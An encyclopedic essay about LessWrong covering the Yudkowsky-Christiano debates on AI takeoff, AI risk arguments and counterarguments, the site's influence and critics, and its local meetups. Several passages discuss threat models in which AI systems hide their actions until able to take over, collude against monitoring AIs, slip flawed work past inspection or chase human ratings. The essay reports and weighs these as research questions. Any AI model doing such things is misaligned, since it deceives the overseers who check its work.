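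In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has almost as great an effect. Yudkowsky disputed the claim about its effect when the two discussed the essay. He pointed out that chimpanzees have most of what makes up a human brain but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also thought regulations would keep many useful inventions out of the economy. He argued that an AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would have a reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. He expected the economy to grow at ordinary rates until AI suddenly killed everyone.

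Christiano argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful or doing science. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that AI might develop differently. In his view, the human case still proved that a fairly small change to a brain can bring many new abilities at once.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how sudden earlier AI progress had been. In a conversation with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy, Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the jump made by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players.

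In his most developed comparison, Yudkowsky imagined an investor who wanted faster cheetahs. The investor would copy falcons and ignore early humans, whose intelligence produced nothing faster than a cheetah until they built machines. Similarly, companies might invest in specialised robots and overlook the research that leads to AGI. Christiano replied that the important date was when AI could help people design robots and better AI, which he expected to happen years before AI could take over. Yudkowsky thought that by the time an AI could replace human designers, the world would be about to end or would already have ended.

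The two men would need to settle how long AI can speed up research before it can overpower people, which that exchange shows more clearly than the talk of smooth and sudden curves. Researchers can use AI to work on alignment if the gap is several years, but not if it is a few weeks. One reader wondered why the dispute mattered so much, since both men thought alignment was difficult and AI companies should take more care.

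### The search for a bet

Christiano offered to bet on almost any question about AI and expected to win more often than he lost. Yudkowsky found it hard to name a question to bet on. His view implied that most of the future is unpredictable, and whenever he suggested an event, Christiano seemed to say it was too unlike the conditions he had in mind.

In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample. EfficientZero, a new program, had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. In the log of their last conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky first tried to establish how large the improvement was. Yudkowsky had imagined the previous method needed at least ten times as many frames, but the independent writer Gwern Branwen estimated about four times. Christiano thought a fourfold improvement was close to the usual rate, since he estimated the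 previous two years' improvements at roughly fourfold and twofold. He also doubted that many researchers had been competing on this test.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who was reading the log, asked why the discussion hadn't stopped once they had the smaller estimate. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then published similar results, which made it less likely that outsiders had overtaken the largest labs. Yudkowsky conceded, "you win a Bayes point", meaning Christiano had given a higher probability to what happened. This is one of the clearest concessions in the series, and it came partly because Karnofsky could read the argument from the beginning and ask an obvious question.

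Christiano also made forecasts for 2024. He expected real-time machine translation to be about as good as a strong bilingual typist. He gave Tesla a one-third chance of achieving full self-driving, and if Tesla failed, he gave its rival Waymo a 10 per cent chance of operating in about half of America's big cities. Neither happened by the end of that year. These forecasts didn't test the disagreement, because Yudkowsky gave no competing figures and also expected very good translation to be possible.

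Christiano and Yudkowsky finally settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave AI less than an 8 per cent chance of a gold medal by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. They bet reputation rather than money, and measured credit in "bits", the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If AI succeeded, the ratio would be 16 to 8, and Yudkowsky would get one bit. If it failed, the ratio would be 92 to 84, and Christiano would get only about 0.13 bits, because both thought failure was likely.

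The last conversation on MIRI's list is between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, about why an AI's abilities might extend to new situations more readily than its good behaviour. An open question session on LessWrong, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, followed and drew 199 comments. Scott Alexander also retold the debates for a wider audience on Astral Codex Ten, where *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* begins with the same 2008 argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson.

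### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". The title and one of the answers in the post were April Fool's jokes, but his pessimism was sincere. According to the summary in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he argued that humanity was very likely doomed because nobody had a plan for alignment that could plausibly work, so people should try to increase the logarithm of the odds of survival.

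On this scale, doubling the odds always adds the same number of points. Going from a 0.1 per cent chance of survival to about 0.2 per cent earns as many points as going from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. A plan with a higher chance of success also has higher log odds, so the best plan stays the same. The scale is meant to change how people feel about working on a problem they will probably fail to solve. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains that people who believe they have no decent chance often do nothing, even when some actions would still help.

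*Play to your outs*, a reply, accepted the pessimism for the sake of argument but found the attitude depressing. In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. The post recommended focusing on situations where humanity could still survive. Both sides wanted people to keep working, and the best attitude may differ from person to person.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) challenged the pessimism itself. The writer disagreed with the claim, which they had often heard, that Yudkowsky had an exceptional record of thinking about AI, because some of his older predictions had been wrong and others looked overconfident. The writer also worried about the damage if many people in the community came to believe they would almost certainly die soon. A poor record is a reason not to rely on Yudkowsky's confidence, but it doesn't answer his arguments,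 which he published in full two months after the April post.

### The list of lethalities and Christiano's reply

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He called it "a poorly organized list of individual rants". He had tried to write something better, but different readers wanted him to address different objections first, and he preferred publishing the list to publishing nothing.

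Christiano answered later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which began with a long list of agreements. He agreed that there was a good chance of powerful AI deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, that dangerous systems might arrive soon and without any consensus about the risk, and that governments might respond badly even if there was a consensus. The table pairs some of Yudkowsky's main claims with Christiano's replies.

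| Yudkowsky's claim | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|
| People have to align the first dangerously capable AI correctly, because a failure will kill them | This is true, but they can learn a lot from failures with weaker systems beforehand |
| A very intelligent AI could quickly invent nanotechnology and kill everyone at once | Weaker AI will already have transformed research by then, or killed people in more ordinary ways |
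| Someone has to use AI for a pivotal act | Many smaller steps can reduce the risk, including AI's help with alignment research |
| People can't safely check the work of an AI that is much more intelligent than they are | In almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it |
| Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but they want other things, so training won't reliably give an AI the intended goal | Developers can shape training deliberately, which makes it more like breeding animals. People bred to be friendly would probably be friendly |
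| Several AIs would cooperate against the people who set them to watch one another | Developers can train AIs to find faults in one another's proposals, whatever the AIs would prefer |

The two men disagree most about what people can learn before the danger is real. Christiano's point about checking fits ordinary experience, but researchers rarely try to hide a fatal flaw. Checking could be much harder if an AI were trying to get flawed work past inspection. His comparison with breeding is also limited, as he acknowledged. It suggests that people could breed for friendliness within the present range of human behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about minds far outside that range.

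The numbered points in "AGI Ruin" made it easy to reply to one claim at a time, which nobody could do with the chat logs. LessWrong users also wrote guides and responses. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* rearranged the list by subject because it was long and hard to follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, who doesn't work in AI safety, wrote *On AGI Ruin* after anonymous sponsors paid him for his time.

Yudkowsky's list and Christiano's reply are among the highest-karma posts in LessWrong's history. Many readers must have upvoted both, even though they contradict each other, so the scores don't show which side readers believed.

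In LessWrong's annual review, users review posts that are at least a year old and vote on them again. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* was written for the review of 2022. One commenter suggested a compromise between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts, in which AI might improve gradually and predictably until it could generate its own high-quality training data, then leap to superintelligence.

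### Grace's gaps in the argument

Katja Grace, who led the research group AI Impacts, examined the whole case. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduced it to three steps:

1. Superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals.
2. If they do, most of their goals will be bad for people.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

Grace looked for weak points in every step of the argument. She argued that "goal-directed" can mean anything from tending to get useful things done to planning every action around a single aim. Companies have reasons to build the first kind of system, but it isn't clear that they will get the second, more dangerous kind. An AI's values might also be close enough to human ones. Image generators can produce convincing human faces although no one wrote down exactly what makes a face look right. Greater intelligence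 may not bring overwhelming power, since much of humanity's success comes from knowledge people have shared and built up over generations.

Her last argument was that the case for AI risk proves too much, because the same reasoning implies that corporations should already have destroyed the world. Corporations also pursue goals, can do things no individual can, and don't share all of humanity's values.

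Soares replied briefly on Twitter. He agreed that systems without strong goals could exist but thought they wouldn't matter. In response to the example of faces, he wanted to see a picture that a program had made as "facelike" as possible, rather than one resembling its training examples. He argued that small errors in an AI's idea of what is good could become enormous once it tried to maximize that good. He also thought that people can't combine into superintelligent corporations, but that if they could, someone would indeed need to give those corporations good values.

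In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) went through Grace's objections one by one. They thought existing work had already answered some, and that others did not apply to a slightly different version of the argument. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the case for AI risk harder to assess, because a critic who finds a fault in one version may have to start again with another.

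Grace could dispute Yudkowsky's near certainty without showing that AI is safe. If each of her three steps had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 51 per cent chance of being true. That would still be a terrible risk, but much lower than Yudkowsky's estimate.

### Pope and the comparison with evolution

In early 2023 Yudkowsky said on the podcast Bankless that AI was almost sure to end humanity. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). Pope had noticed that optimists seldom engaged with the details of Yudkowsky's case. He cited Hanson's explanation that small groups with unusual beliefs develop their own language, which outsiders don't bother to learn, so the outsiders' objections stay general. Pope had learned the language, and he went through the interview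 claim by claim.

Pope's most important objection was to Yudkowsky's comparison of AI training with evolution. Yudkowsky often pointed out that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet they love ice cream and use contraception. Pope replied that evolution shapes a person's values only indirectly, through genes that set up a brain, which then learns from its own experience. People like ice cream because they have eaten it and their brains rewarded them for it. On this view, AI developers should avoid rewarding bad behaviour, and they have no reason to expect training to produce goals unconnected with what they reward.

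This weakens the evolutionary argument a good deal, but in practice developers can only reward what looks good to them, so they could reward bad behaviour without knowing it. Ngo had raised this problem with Yudkowsky in 2021, when he described an AI that learns to do whatever earns a high rating from people instead of what they want.

Yudkowsky commented that Pope's essay was long and asked him to pick its strongest point for a reply. This annoyed some readers, because critics had often been told to study the community's arguments before rejecting them, and Pope had done so. Others thought Yudkowsky had already debated critics at length and couldn't answer everyone in full. A full reply to such a thorough essay could take several days, whereas the earlier chat-log format had ensured that both sides took part.

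### Whether anyone could slow AI down

Most of the discussion in 2021 was about how to survive AGI, on the assumption that someone would build it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that people should also consider preventing or delaying AGI. She found it odd that a community worried about a "doom machine" had thought much more about building a better machine first than about not building one.

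Many people had dismissed the idea of slowing down AI because they believed companies and countries were in an arms race. Grace replied that in an ordinary arms race, each side would rather win than have nobody win. If AI is likely to kill the winners too, she argued, they gain nothing by coming first, and anyone who understands this has a selfish reason to slow down. She also gave examples of valuable technologies that people have largely left alone without a worldwide treaty, such as human cloning and human genetic modification.

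By contrast, Yudkowsky had argued in his list that if the leading companies stopped, others would soon catch up, because GPUs were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better methods. Grace's examples don't fully answer this argument, because AI earns money quickly and has obvious benefits, while few companies would have got rich from human cloning. But even a temporary delay can be worthwhile.

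Shah objected that slowing down might make a later AI more dangerous. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could build a much more powerful system in a single step when they resumed. Another commenter thought safety research was held back mainly by a shortage of good ideas and people rather than time, but believed AI companies could show a lot more restraint without harming their own interests. A third complained that Grace's examples of slowing down had little in common. For example, someone who supports stricter testing before a release may oppose a ban on research.

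A LessWrong user who later reviewed the post recalled that many people, including the reviewer, had adopted slowing AI as a goal around the time it appeared. The reviewer thought the post had probably been very influential and still agreed with most of its arguments, but felt that events had partly justified an early reluctance about the strategy.

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that the release of ChatGPT and the public discussion that followed had provided a "glimmer of hope" for meaningful regulation. It moved its main effort from technical alignment research to policy and communications. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) gave the objective as convincing major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, which none had done as of December 2026.

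### The predictions since tested

The olympiad bet produced the clearest result. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal standard. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Google also announced a gold-level result. In a post on that result, Willison noted that Google's specialised systems had earned a silver medal a year earlier, but people had to translate the problems into formal language for them, and some solutions took up to three days.

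The terms of the bet were slightly unclear. The official challenge it was based on required the AI to be publicly available before the contest. These models weren't, but Yudkowsky had objected to that condition from the start. Christiano clarified on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he hoped to settle the bet based on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. By that standard Yudkowsky won. Someone who had trusted both men equally on this question should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one.

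Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals revealed little about AI's progress. Both systems solved the same five of the six problems, which were no harder than problems AI could already solve. Both failed the sixth, which was much harder than any problem AI had solved. But Epoch AI was comparing the result with what AI could do in the summer of 2025. The bet was about two people's expectations in early 2022, so Yudkowsky still deserves credit.

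The result shows that progress was faster than Christiano expected. It is much weaker evidence that progress comes in sudden jumps, since the gold medals came a year after a silver. The medals also went to large companies that were being closely watched, as Christiano's view would suggest. He had called it a central assumption of his view that the most important AI would come from a crowded, well-funded field, and so far it has.

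Yudkowsky's doubts about simply enlarging models like GPT-3 are harder to judge. Today's leading systems grew out of those models, and by late 2026 they were proving conjectures that had been open for decades. But developers also trained them to reason by rewarding correct answers, and the systems do better when they spend more computing power on a problem. In 2021 Yudkowsky had expected dangerous AI to improve with extra computing power in this way, which GPT-3 didn't. His position at the time also allowed for an AI that was superhuman at mathematics and otherwise harmless, so the new proofs don't settle his argument with Ngo.

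Christiano's forecast about the economy remains open because the world economy has not yet doubled within a four-year or one-year period. The central question, whether people will lose control of an AI much more intelligent than they are, can't be tested until someone builds one.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) treated this as a serious weakness. They argued that Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on theory and analogies where it should give evidence. All three have an interest in the answer, because they work at Mechanize, a company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world. But their complaint is close to Christiano's in 2021, when he kept asking Yudkowsky for a prediction that could be checked within a few years.

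Yudkowsky has not softened his conclusion. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes his book with Soares and reports that the two believe all life on Earth will end if the AI companies succeed in building what they are trying to build.

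## What influence the site has had, and what its critics say

LessWrong has readers in AI companies and governments, and many AI safety researchers say it helped their careers. It is harder to show that anyone made better decisions because of what they read there. Some critics think the site has done harm, partly by drawing ambitious people into building the technology its writers warn about.

### Open Philanthropy's surveys

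The best evidence that LessWrong has been beneficial comes from two surveys by Open Philanthropy, then one of the site's main funders. Open Philanthropy asked people whose work it considered valuable what had influenced them.

For the 2020 survey, advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity recommended people whose careers had come to look much more promising since mid-2017. Open Philanthropy reports that 217 of the 242 people it invited completed the questionnaire. Respondents were paid $200 for what was probably about three hours' work. Advisers then weighted each person by how much good they expected that person's career to do, so helping someone with a weight of 100 counted twice as much as helping someone with a weight of 50.

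Open Philanthropy used the weighted answers to estimate what each organisation had spent per "impact point". Lightcone Infrastructure included the results in its December 2025 appeal:

| Organisation | Cost per impact point |
|---|---|
| SPARC, a programme run mostly by volunteers | $9 |
| LessWrong 2.0 | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, with the EA Forum | $223 |
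| CFAR | $273 |

By this measure, LessWrong had as much influence as 80,000 Hours for about half the money, and as much as the Centre for Effective Altruism for about a fifth. SPARC's figure leaves out the value of its volunteers' time.

The weights are rough guesses, and some of the advisers worked at organisations in the survey. A few respondents had much larger weights than the rest, so their answers could change the results a lot. The main results hardly changed when Open Philanthropy left out the about 30 per cent of respondents with the lowest weights, but that doesn't test the influence of the respondents with the highest weights.

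Some respondents may also have credited the new LessWrong with what they had learned on the old one, since on average they had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, two years before the new site opened. That would make LessWrong 2.0 look more cost-effective than it was.

In 2023 about 350 people answered a second survey, which asked them to choose their four most important influences from a long list. About 40 of them, or roughly one in nine, chose LessWrong (excluding Yudkowsky's writing). Yudkowsky's writing received 45 mentions, Lightcone's other work received 15, and 80,000 Hours received 125.

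Habryka divided some of these numbers by what the organisations spent between 2020 and early 2023. His published results seem to use periods that vary by organisation, from 3.2 to 3.6 years. The last column below uses 3.25 years for all of them. Lightcone's figure, for example, is 55 ÷ (2.3 × 3.25), or about 7.4.

| Organisation | Mentions | Spending per year | Mentions per $1 million, as published | Recalculated |
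|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3 million | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6 million | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5 million | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | $6 million | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The correction slightly increases Lightcone's lead, but the lead would disappear if 80,000 Hours spent $5.2 million a year instead of about $6 million. Lightcone's total may also count some people twice, because a respondent could choose both LessWrong and Lightcone's other work. Habryka called the calculation "an abuse of numbers" and concluded only that Lightcone could compete with the best alternatives.

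Eli Rose, the grantmaker who assessed LessWrong for Open Philanthropy, thought the surveys were good evidence that the site had affected many careers in AI safety. But he pointed out that people were in the survey because something had already gone well for them. The surveys also asked about harm, but he doubted they captured it properly. Someone who gave up on AI safety after a bad experience on LessWrong would probably never have been invited to take part.

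Rose also accepted that the same discussions might have been better on another platform. The surveys can't test this, because respondents could only report on the sites and organisations that existed. Rohin Shah of DeepMind wrote in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

### Influential readers

In the same appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure said that ideas from LessWrong had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, which it listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI. Leslie (2025) wrote in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel had taken ideas from rationalism or effective altruism.

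This is plausible, but ideas also spread through books, talks and friendships, so it is hard to know how much came from the forum. The influence may also have been selective. All five companies develop advanced AI, which Yudkowsky, LessWrong's most famous writer, wants the world to stop doing. Their leaders may have learned from the site that AI was important without accepting his view of what to do about it.

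The evidence of influence on government is similar. Lightcone cites Dominic Cummings, former chief adviser to British prime minister Boris Johnson, on how a LessWrong post affected the government's response to COVID-19. Cummings was in a position to know what officials were reading, but one insider's statement can't show what they would have done without the post.

Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety, visited China beforehand. He found that people there wanted to discuss almost the same risks that a post on LessWrong or the EA Forum would list, including AI systems that copy themselves and help with chemical or biological weapons. Clifford said he didn't know how much of the similarity came from those sites. He also mentioned years of unofficial talks on AI safety between countries, which could have spread the same vocabulary.

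Lightcone also cites Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, who suggested that Gwern Branwen might have had the best record of predicting AI since about 2019. Branwen posts on LessWrong but also publishes on his own website, so LessWrong deserves only part of the credit.

Habryka also argues that LessWrong users noticed important things early, such as deep learning, cryptocurrency, the COVID-19 pandemic and the failure of many psychology findings to replicate. Some readers became rich by investing accordingly. Looking at what users noticed early is a better test than counting famous readers, because it concerns whether they were right. But Habryka chose the examples after the outcomes were known, and a fair test would also include the subjects that excited users and came to nothing.

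*AI 2027*, a scenario whose website Lightcone built, is the clearest example of wide reach with uncertain benefit. Habryka estimated that about 100 million people had read or watched something about it, and wrote that the American vice president had read the scenario. He gave Lightcone about 30 per cent of the credit for its impact. He thought the scenario's dates were too early, and he guessed that the attention had done good but said this was "certainly not obvious".

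### How people argue on LessWrong

Na and DeDeo (2022), in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, compared how people argue on LessWrong and on Change My View, a section of Reddit. Users of Change My View post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their mind. The LessWrong data contained 25,841 posts and 708,807 replies.

The researchers began with words that express doubt or certainty, such as "likely" and "clearly", and used a program to find words and phrases that tended to appear together on Change My View. The program sorted 1,506 of these into six groups, which the researchers interpreted as six ways of arguing. They then looked for the same groups on LessWrong. The table's last column shows how far above or below the average of 3.53 a LessWrong comment dominated by each pattern scored.

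| Pattern | Typical phrase | Change My View | LessWrong | Effect on LessWrong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal experience | "never felt" | 29.6% | 23.0% | +0.54 |
| Probability | "more likely" | 16.1% | 20.7% | −0.37 |
| Deduction and certainty | "can't prove" | 11.2% | 18.1% | −0.17 |
| Causes and examples | "mainly because" | 15.8% | 15.8% | +0.09 |
| Definitions | "distinction between" | 12.8% | 15.0% | −0.11 |
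| Relevance | "completely irrelevant" | 14.4% | 7.4% | +0.02 |

LessWrong users talked more about probability, proof and definitions than people on Change My View did, and spent about half as much of their argument disputing whether a point was relevant. But they gave higher scores to comments dominated by personal experience (about 4.1 on average) than to those dominated by probability (about 3.2), even though the site teaches probabilistic reasoning.

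This finding is less damning than it sounds. The program counted words and could not distinguish good reasoning from bad. It also counted "definitely agree" as a sign of personal argument, so some of the popular comments may just have been friendly. The penalty for comments about probability was smaller in each of the five subjects the researchers list than it was overall, and in discussions of AI these comments scored almost the same as the average.

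Votes are also a poor measure of persuasion. On Change My View, comments about probability were 15 per cent more likely than average to change someone's mind, but they received no more upvotes. LessWrong had no way for users to mark a changed mind, so Na and DeDeo could not test whether its users found these comments persuasive. SFF, which also funds LessWrong, paid for part of the research.

### The comparison with a cult

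Leslie considers rationalism "an admirable project in many ways" and credits it with some of the most exciting thinkers of the past decade. But he warns that people who push too hard on rationality can end up in fantasy. Someone who has learned to follow every argument to its conclusion, however uncomfortable, may lose the ordinary caution that would have stopped them from acting on a bad argument.

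Duncan's main example in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) is the Zizians, a small group around Ziz LaSota that broke away from the rationalist community. He writes that people have linked its members to six deaths. He also mentions psychological workshops that some former participants considered coercive.

Duncan is much more hostile than Leslie, but he is perceptive about the community's resemblance to a religion. In December 2025 nearly 500 people, many of them from organisations working on AI, attended a winter ceremony in Berkeley with a choir, readings and lights that gradually went out. When the room was darkest, Raymond Arnold, one of LessWrong's developers, told them he didn't think humanity was going to survive. Arnold has called himself a "village priest". *Rationalists* (2026), Futures Garden's critical introduction to the movement, likewise calls its social life "A Church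 of Reason".

LessWrong lacks some features that people usually associate with a cult, and a group can have rituals and shared beliefs without being one. Anyone can read the arguments, and users can leave easily, as most of the best writers did in the 2010s. Yudkowsky stopped running the site long ago, and one of its highest-scoring posts is Paul Christiano's list of disagreements with him.

These facts are more reassuring about the forum than about the groups around it. Someone who lives with other rationalists, works for them and depends on them for money can't leave as easily as someone who only reads the site. The Zizians are an extreme case and weak evidence about the average reader, but a public website can introduce people to private groups that nobody supervises.

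The charge of insularity is harder to answer. Open Philanthropy's surveys are themselves insular, because advisers from the network chose promising people, mostly from the same network, and then judged the value of their careers. Rose is a useful exception, because he felt little personal connection to LessWrong and still thought its effect on AI safety had been strongly positive. But he was a professional funder of the field and shared its view of which problems mattered.

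### Neoreaction

Neoreaction is an anti-democratic political movement that formed around the blogger Curtis Yarvin. Critics connect it with LessWrong because some of its supporters joined discussions there. Duncan accuses the wider rationalist community of incubating "race science, and an affection for autocracy", and traces a path from a blogger who wanted to abolish democracy to the office of the American vice president.

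Few LessWrong users ever accepted neoreaction. In the community's 2014 survey, 1.9 per cent of the 1,503 respondents, or fewer than 30 people, identified with it.

A small group can still have a large effect on a forum. One persistent user, Eugine_Nier, used several accounts to punish people who disliked the far right. LessWrong's tolerance of unpopular opinions also gave neoreactionaries patient readers whom they might not have found elsewhere. The survey is good evidence against the claim that LessWrong was a neoreactionary site, but it doesn't measure how many people first met these ideas there and adopted them later, or how many left because they didn't want to share a forum with neoreactionaries.

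### Whether LessWrong sped up AI

If LessWrong did influence the heads of the leading AI companies, it may have helped create the danger it warns about. For years its writers told talented and ambitious readers that AI would be the most powerful technology in history. Some readers decided to try to prevent a disaster, but others could reasonably have concluded that they should build the technology first. Futures Garden traces the ideas behind OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to the rationalist movement.

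People at Lightcone have worried about something similar. When Lightcone closed its rented offices in Berkeley, Habryka questioned whether it should keep putting so much money and effort into things that "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us". His doubts appear on the EA Forum page *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*. A colleague added that the offices also took up the team's time, caused stress, and distracted it from other projects it wanted to do. The colleague had recently interviewed the leaders of the three organisations with their main office there and 13 other people.

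Blaming LessWrong for the AI companies while giving it no credit for the field of AI safety would be inconsistent, because both grew out of the same conversations. Without the companies or the field, the world might have reached powerful AI a little later, but with fewer people who had thought about the risks. Whether that would have been better depends on how much later powerful AI would have arrived and whether anyone would have used the extra time well, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

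The effect was probably greatest when few investors or scientists took advanced AI seriously and a small group of enthusiasts could make a difference. AI companies now have so much money and commercial interest behind them that another post on LessWrong is unlikely to speed them up noticeably, so the criticism is a weaker reason to close the site today, even if it is right about the past.

### The wrong messengers

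Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, thinks the future may depend mostly on whether powerful people take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, which may in turn depend on who warns them. He wrote that they might listen to respected professors such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but dismiss "nerdy weirdos like many of us here", in which case it might have been better if LessWrong had never existed.

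Kokotajlo was explaining why he and his wife had just given Lightcone $10,000, so he evidently didn't think this was the most likely outcome. He admired the organisation's honesty and expected any harm to come from the community's reputation rather than from bad behaviour.

The reputation appears to have drawbacks. In October 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure built the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party could win more elections. When Lightcone described this work in its appeal, the report's team asked it to add that they had hired Lightcone only for its skill with websites and did not endorse its other activities or philosophical views.

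In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Duncan responded that the public could not judge the warning without understanding the subculture behind the loudest voices on AI risk. He then wrote about its rituals, feuds and sex lives, which is the kind of reaction Kokotajlo feared. Duncan has a point that people who ask for the public's trust should expect questions about their judgement, but the community's private life is poor evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

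According to Duncan, Coxon's note of warning still had more than 100 million views within a day, and more than two dozen members of Congress said something had to be done. Coxon was harder to dismiss than an anonymous forum user because he had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he resigned two months before he would have received his shares in the company.

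## Local groups and meetups

Readers of Overcoming Bias were meeting in person a year before LessWrong opened. When Hanson was due to visit the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2008, *OB Meetup Millbrae Thu 21 Feb 7pm* asked readers to vote on whether they would come to dinner, because the choice of restaurant depended on how many were coming. *Classic Sichuan in Millbrae Thu Feb 21 7pm* (2008) reported that 15 answered "Definitely" and 27 "Maybe".

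Later that year, a reader who didn't plan to attend the next gathering complained in the comments on *Bay Area Meetup for Singularity Summit* that three extroverts had dominated the conversation at the last one. By December the Bay Area had regular meetings where people could present a paper or an idea. Yudkowsky (2008) didn't want to announce every meeting on the blog, so he told readers in *Bay Area Meetup Wed 12/10 @8pm* to sign up for a separate mailing service, which gave the group its own way to reach members before the forum existed.

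In March 2009, the month LessWrong opened to ordinary users, Salamon (2009) invited readers of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong to a Bay Area meetup (*Bay area OB/LW meetup, today, Sunday, March 29, at 5pm*). Yudkowsky commented that he had got home at 4:08 the next morning and that the evening had been "epic".

### New York and the groups that followed

The New York group also began with Hanson, when about 15 people came to meet him on 24 April 2009 while he was in the city for a conference. According to LessWrong Wiki's *NYC meetup group* (2018), Will Ryan handed out business cards and set up a mailing list. In August another member, Jasen Murray, promised to be at a fixed place for at least two hours, twice a month, regardless of who else came. People who liked Murray began coming, and the meetings became regular.

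Ryan took over Less Wrong NYC in April 2010. The group started meeting every week, moved from a diner to a private home, and spent less time on theory and more on members' problems. It also banned long discussions of advanced AI, a year after LessWrong lifted its own ban. That October, Ryan told everyone on the mailing list to reply or be removed, to find out who was really interested. Members began setting weekly goals and reporting on them. In February 2011, the group advertised a public class on the first part of the Sequences.

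The next month Ryan wrote on LessWrong that he hadn't known life could be so much fun. Members went camping and sang karaoke together, and greeted each other with hugs. He also mentioned that several had left their partners and some had started relationships within the group. One reader responded "Cult alert." Another was tired of hearing this whenever rationalists showed as much organisation as a model railway club.

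Readers in Sydney, Helsinki and Ohio planned to use Ryan's advice in their own groups. LessWrong's *Meetups & Local Communities (topic)*, an index of posts, includes a report from Moscow in March 2013 and one on a public lecture in Melbourne that August. Members of the Moscow group later ran a community centre and in 2018 published a review of its first three years. The index calls New York the oldest group, though the Bay Area's regular meetings began at least four months earlier.

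### How a group starts and keeps going

A group can start with one person who picks a time and place. Ryan advised organisers to do this before asking for opinions, because trying to suit everyone usually ended in indecision. The organiser then posts a notice on LessWrong, which shows events on a map. For example, Kayla gave the address of a tea house in *Washington* (2025), warned that it had other branches, and linked to the group's newsletter and Facebook page. Only two people had RSVP'd on LessWrong.

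*SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere* (mingyuan, 2017) gives the best description of an ordinary first meeting. It summarises reports on 43 gatherings of Alexander's readers. mingyuan is the username of the person who later coordinated meetups worldwide. On average, about 17 people came, mostly aged 20 to 35, and at the few meetings where gender was recorded, at least 78 per cent were men. They met in cafés, pubs, parks and homes, split into groups of about seven, and talked for between an hour and a half and six hours. They discussed blogs, AI, politics, books and programming. Some broke the ice by arguing about whether Yudkowsky or Alexander was the "rightful caliph".

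mingyuan recommended name tags, little structure at a first meeting, and a computer for collecting email addresses, because some people's handwriting is illegible. Regular meetings need more planning. One organiser of a reading group on the Sequences lost an hour because the room was too small, and then realised that nobody had decided what to do once people arrived.

The group in Sofia discussed an essay, story or book once a month and sometimes met for dinner, a walk or a film, according to a 2022 notice reproduced on Scene Wiki, an index to Alexander's blog. Six to eight of the group's 13 members usually came. They invited newcomers to their online chat only after meeting them in person.

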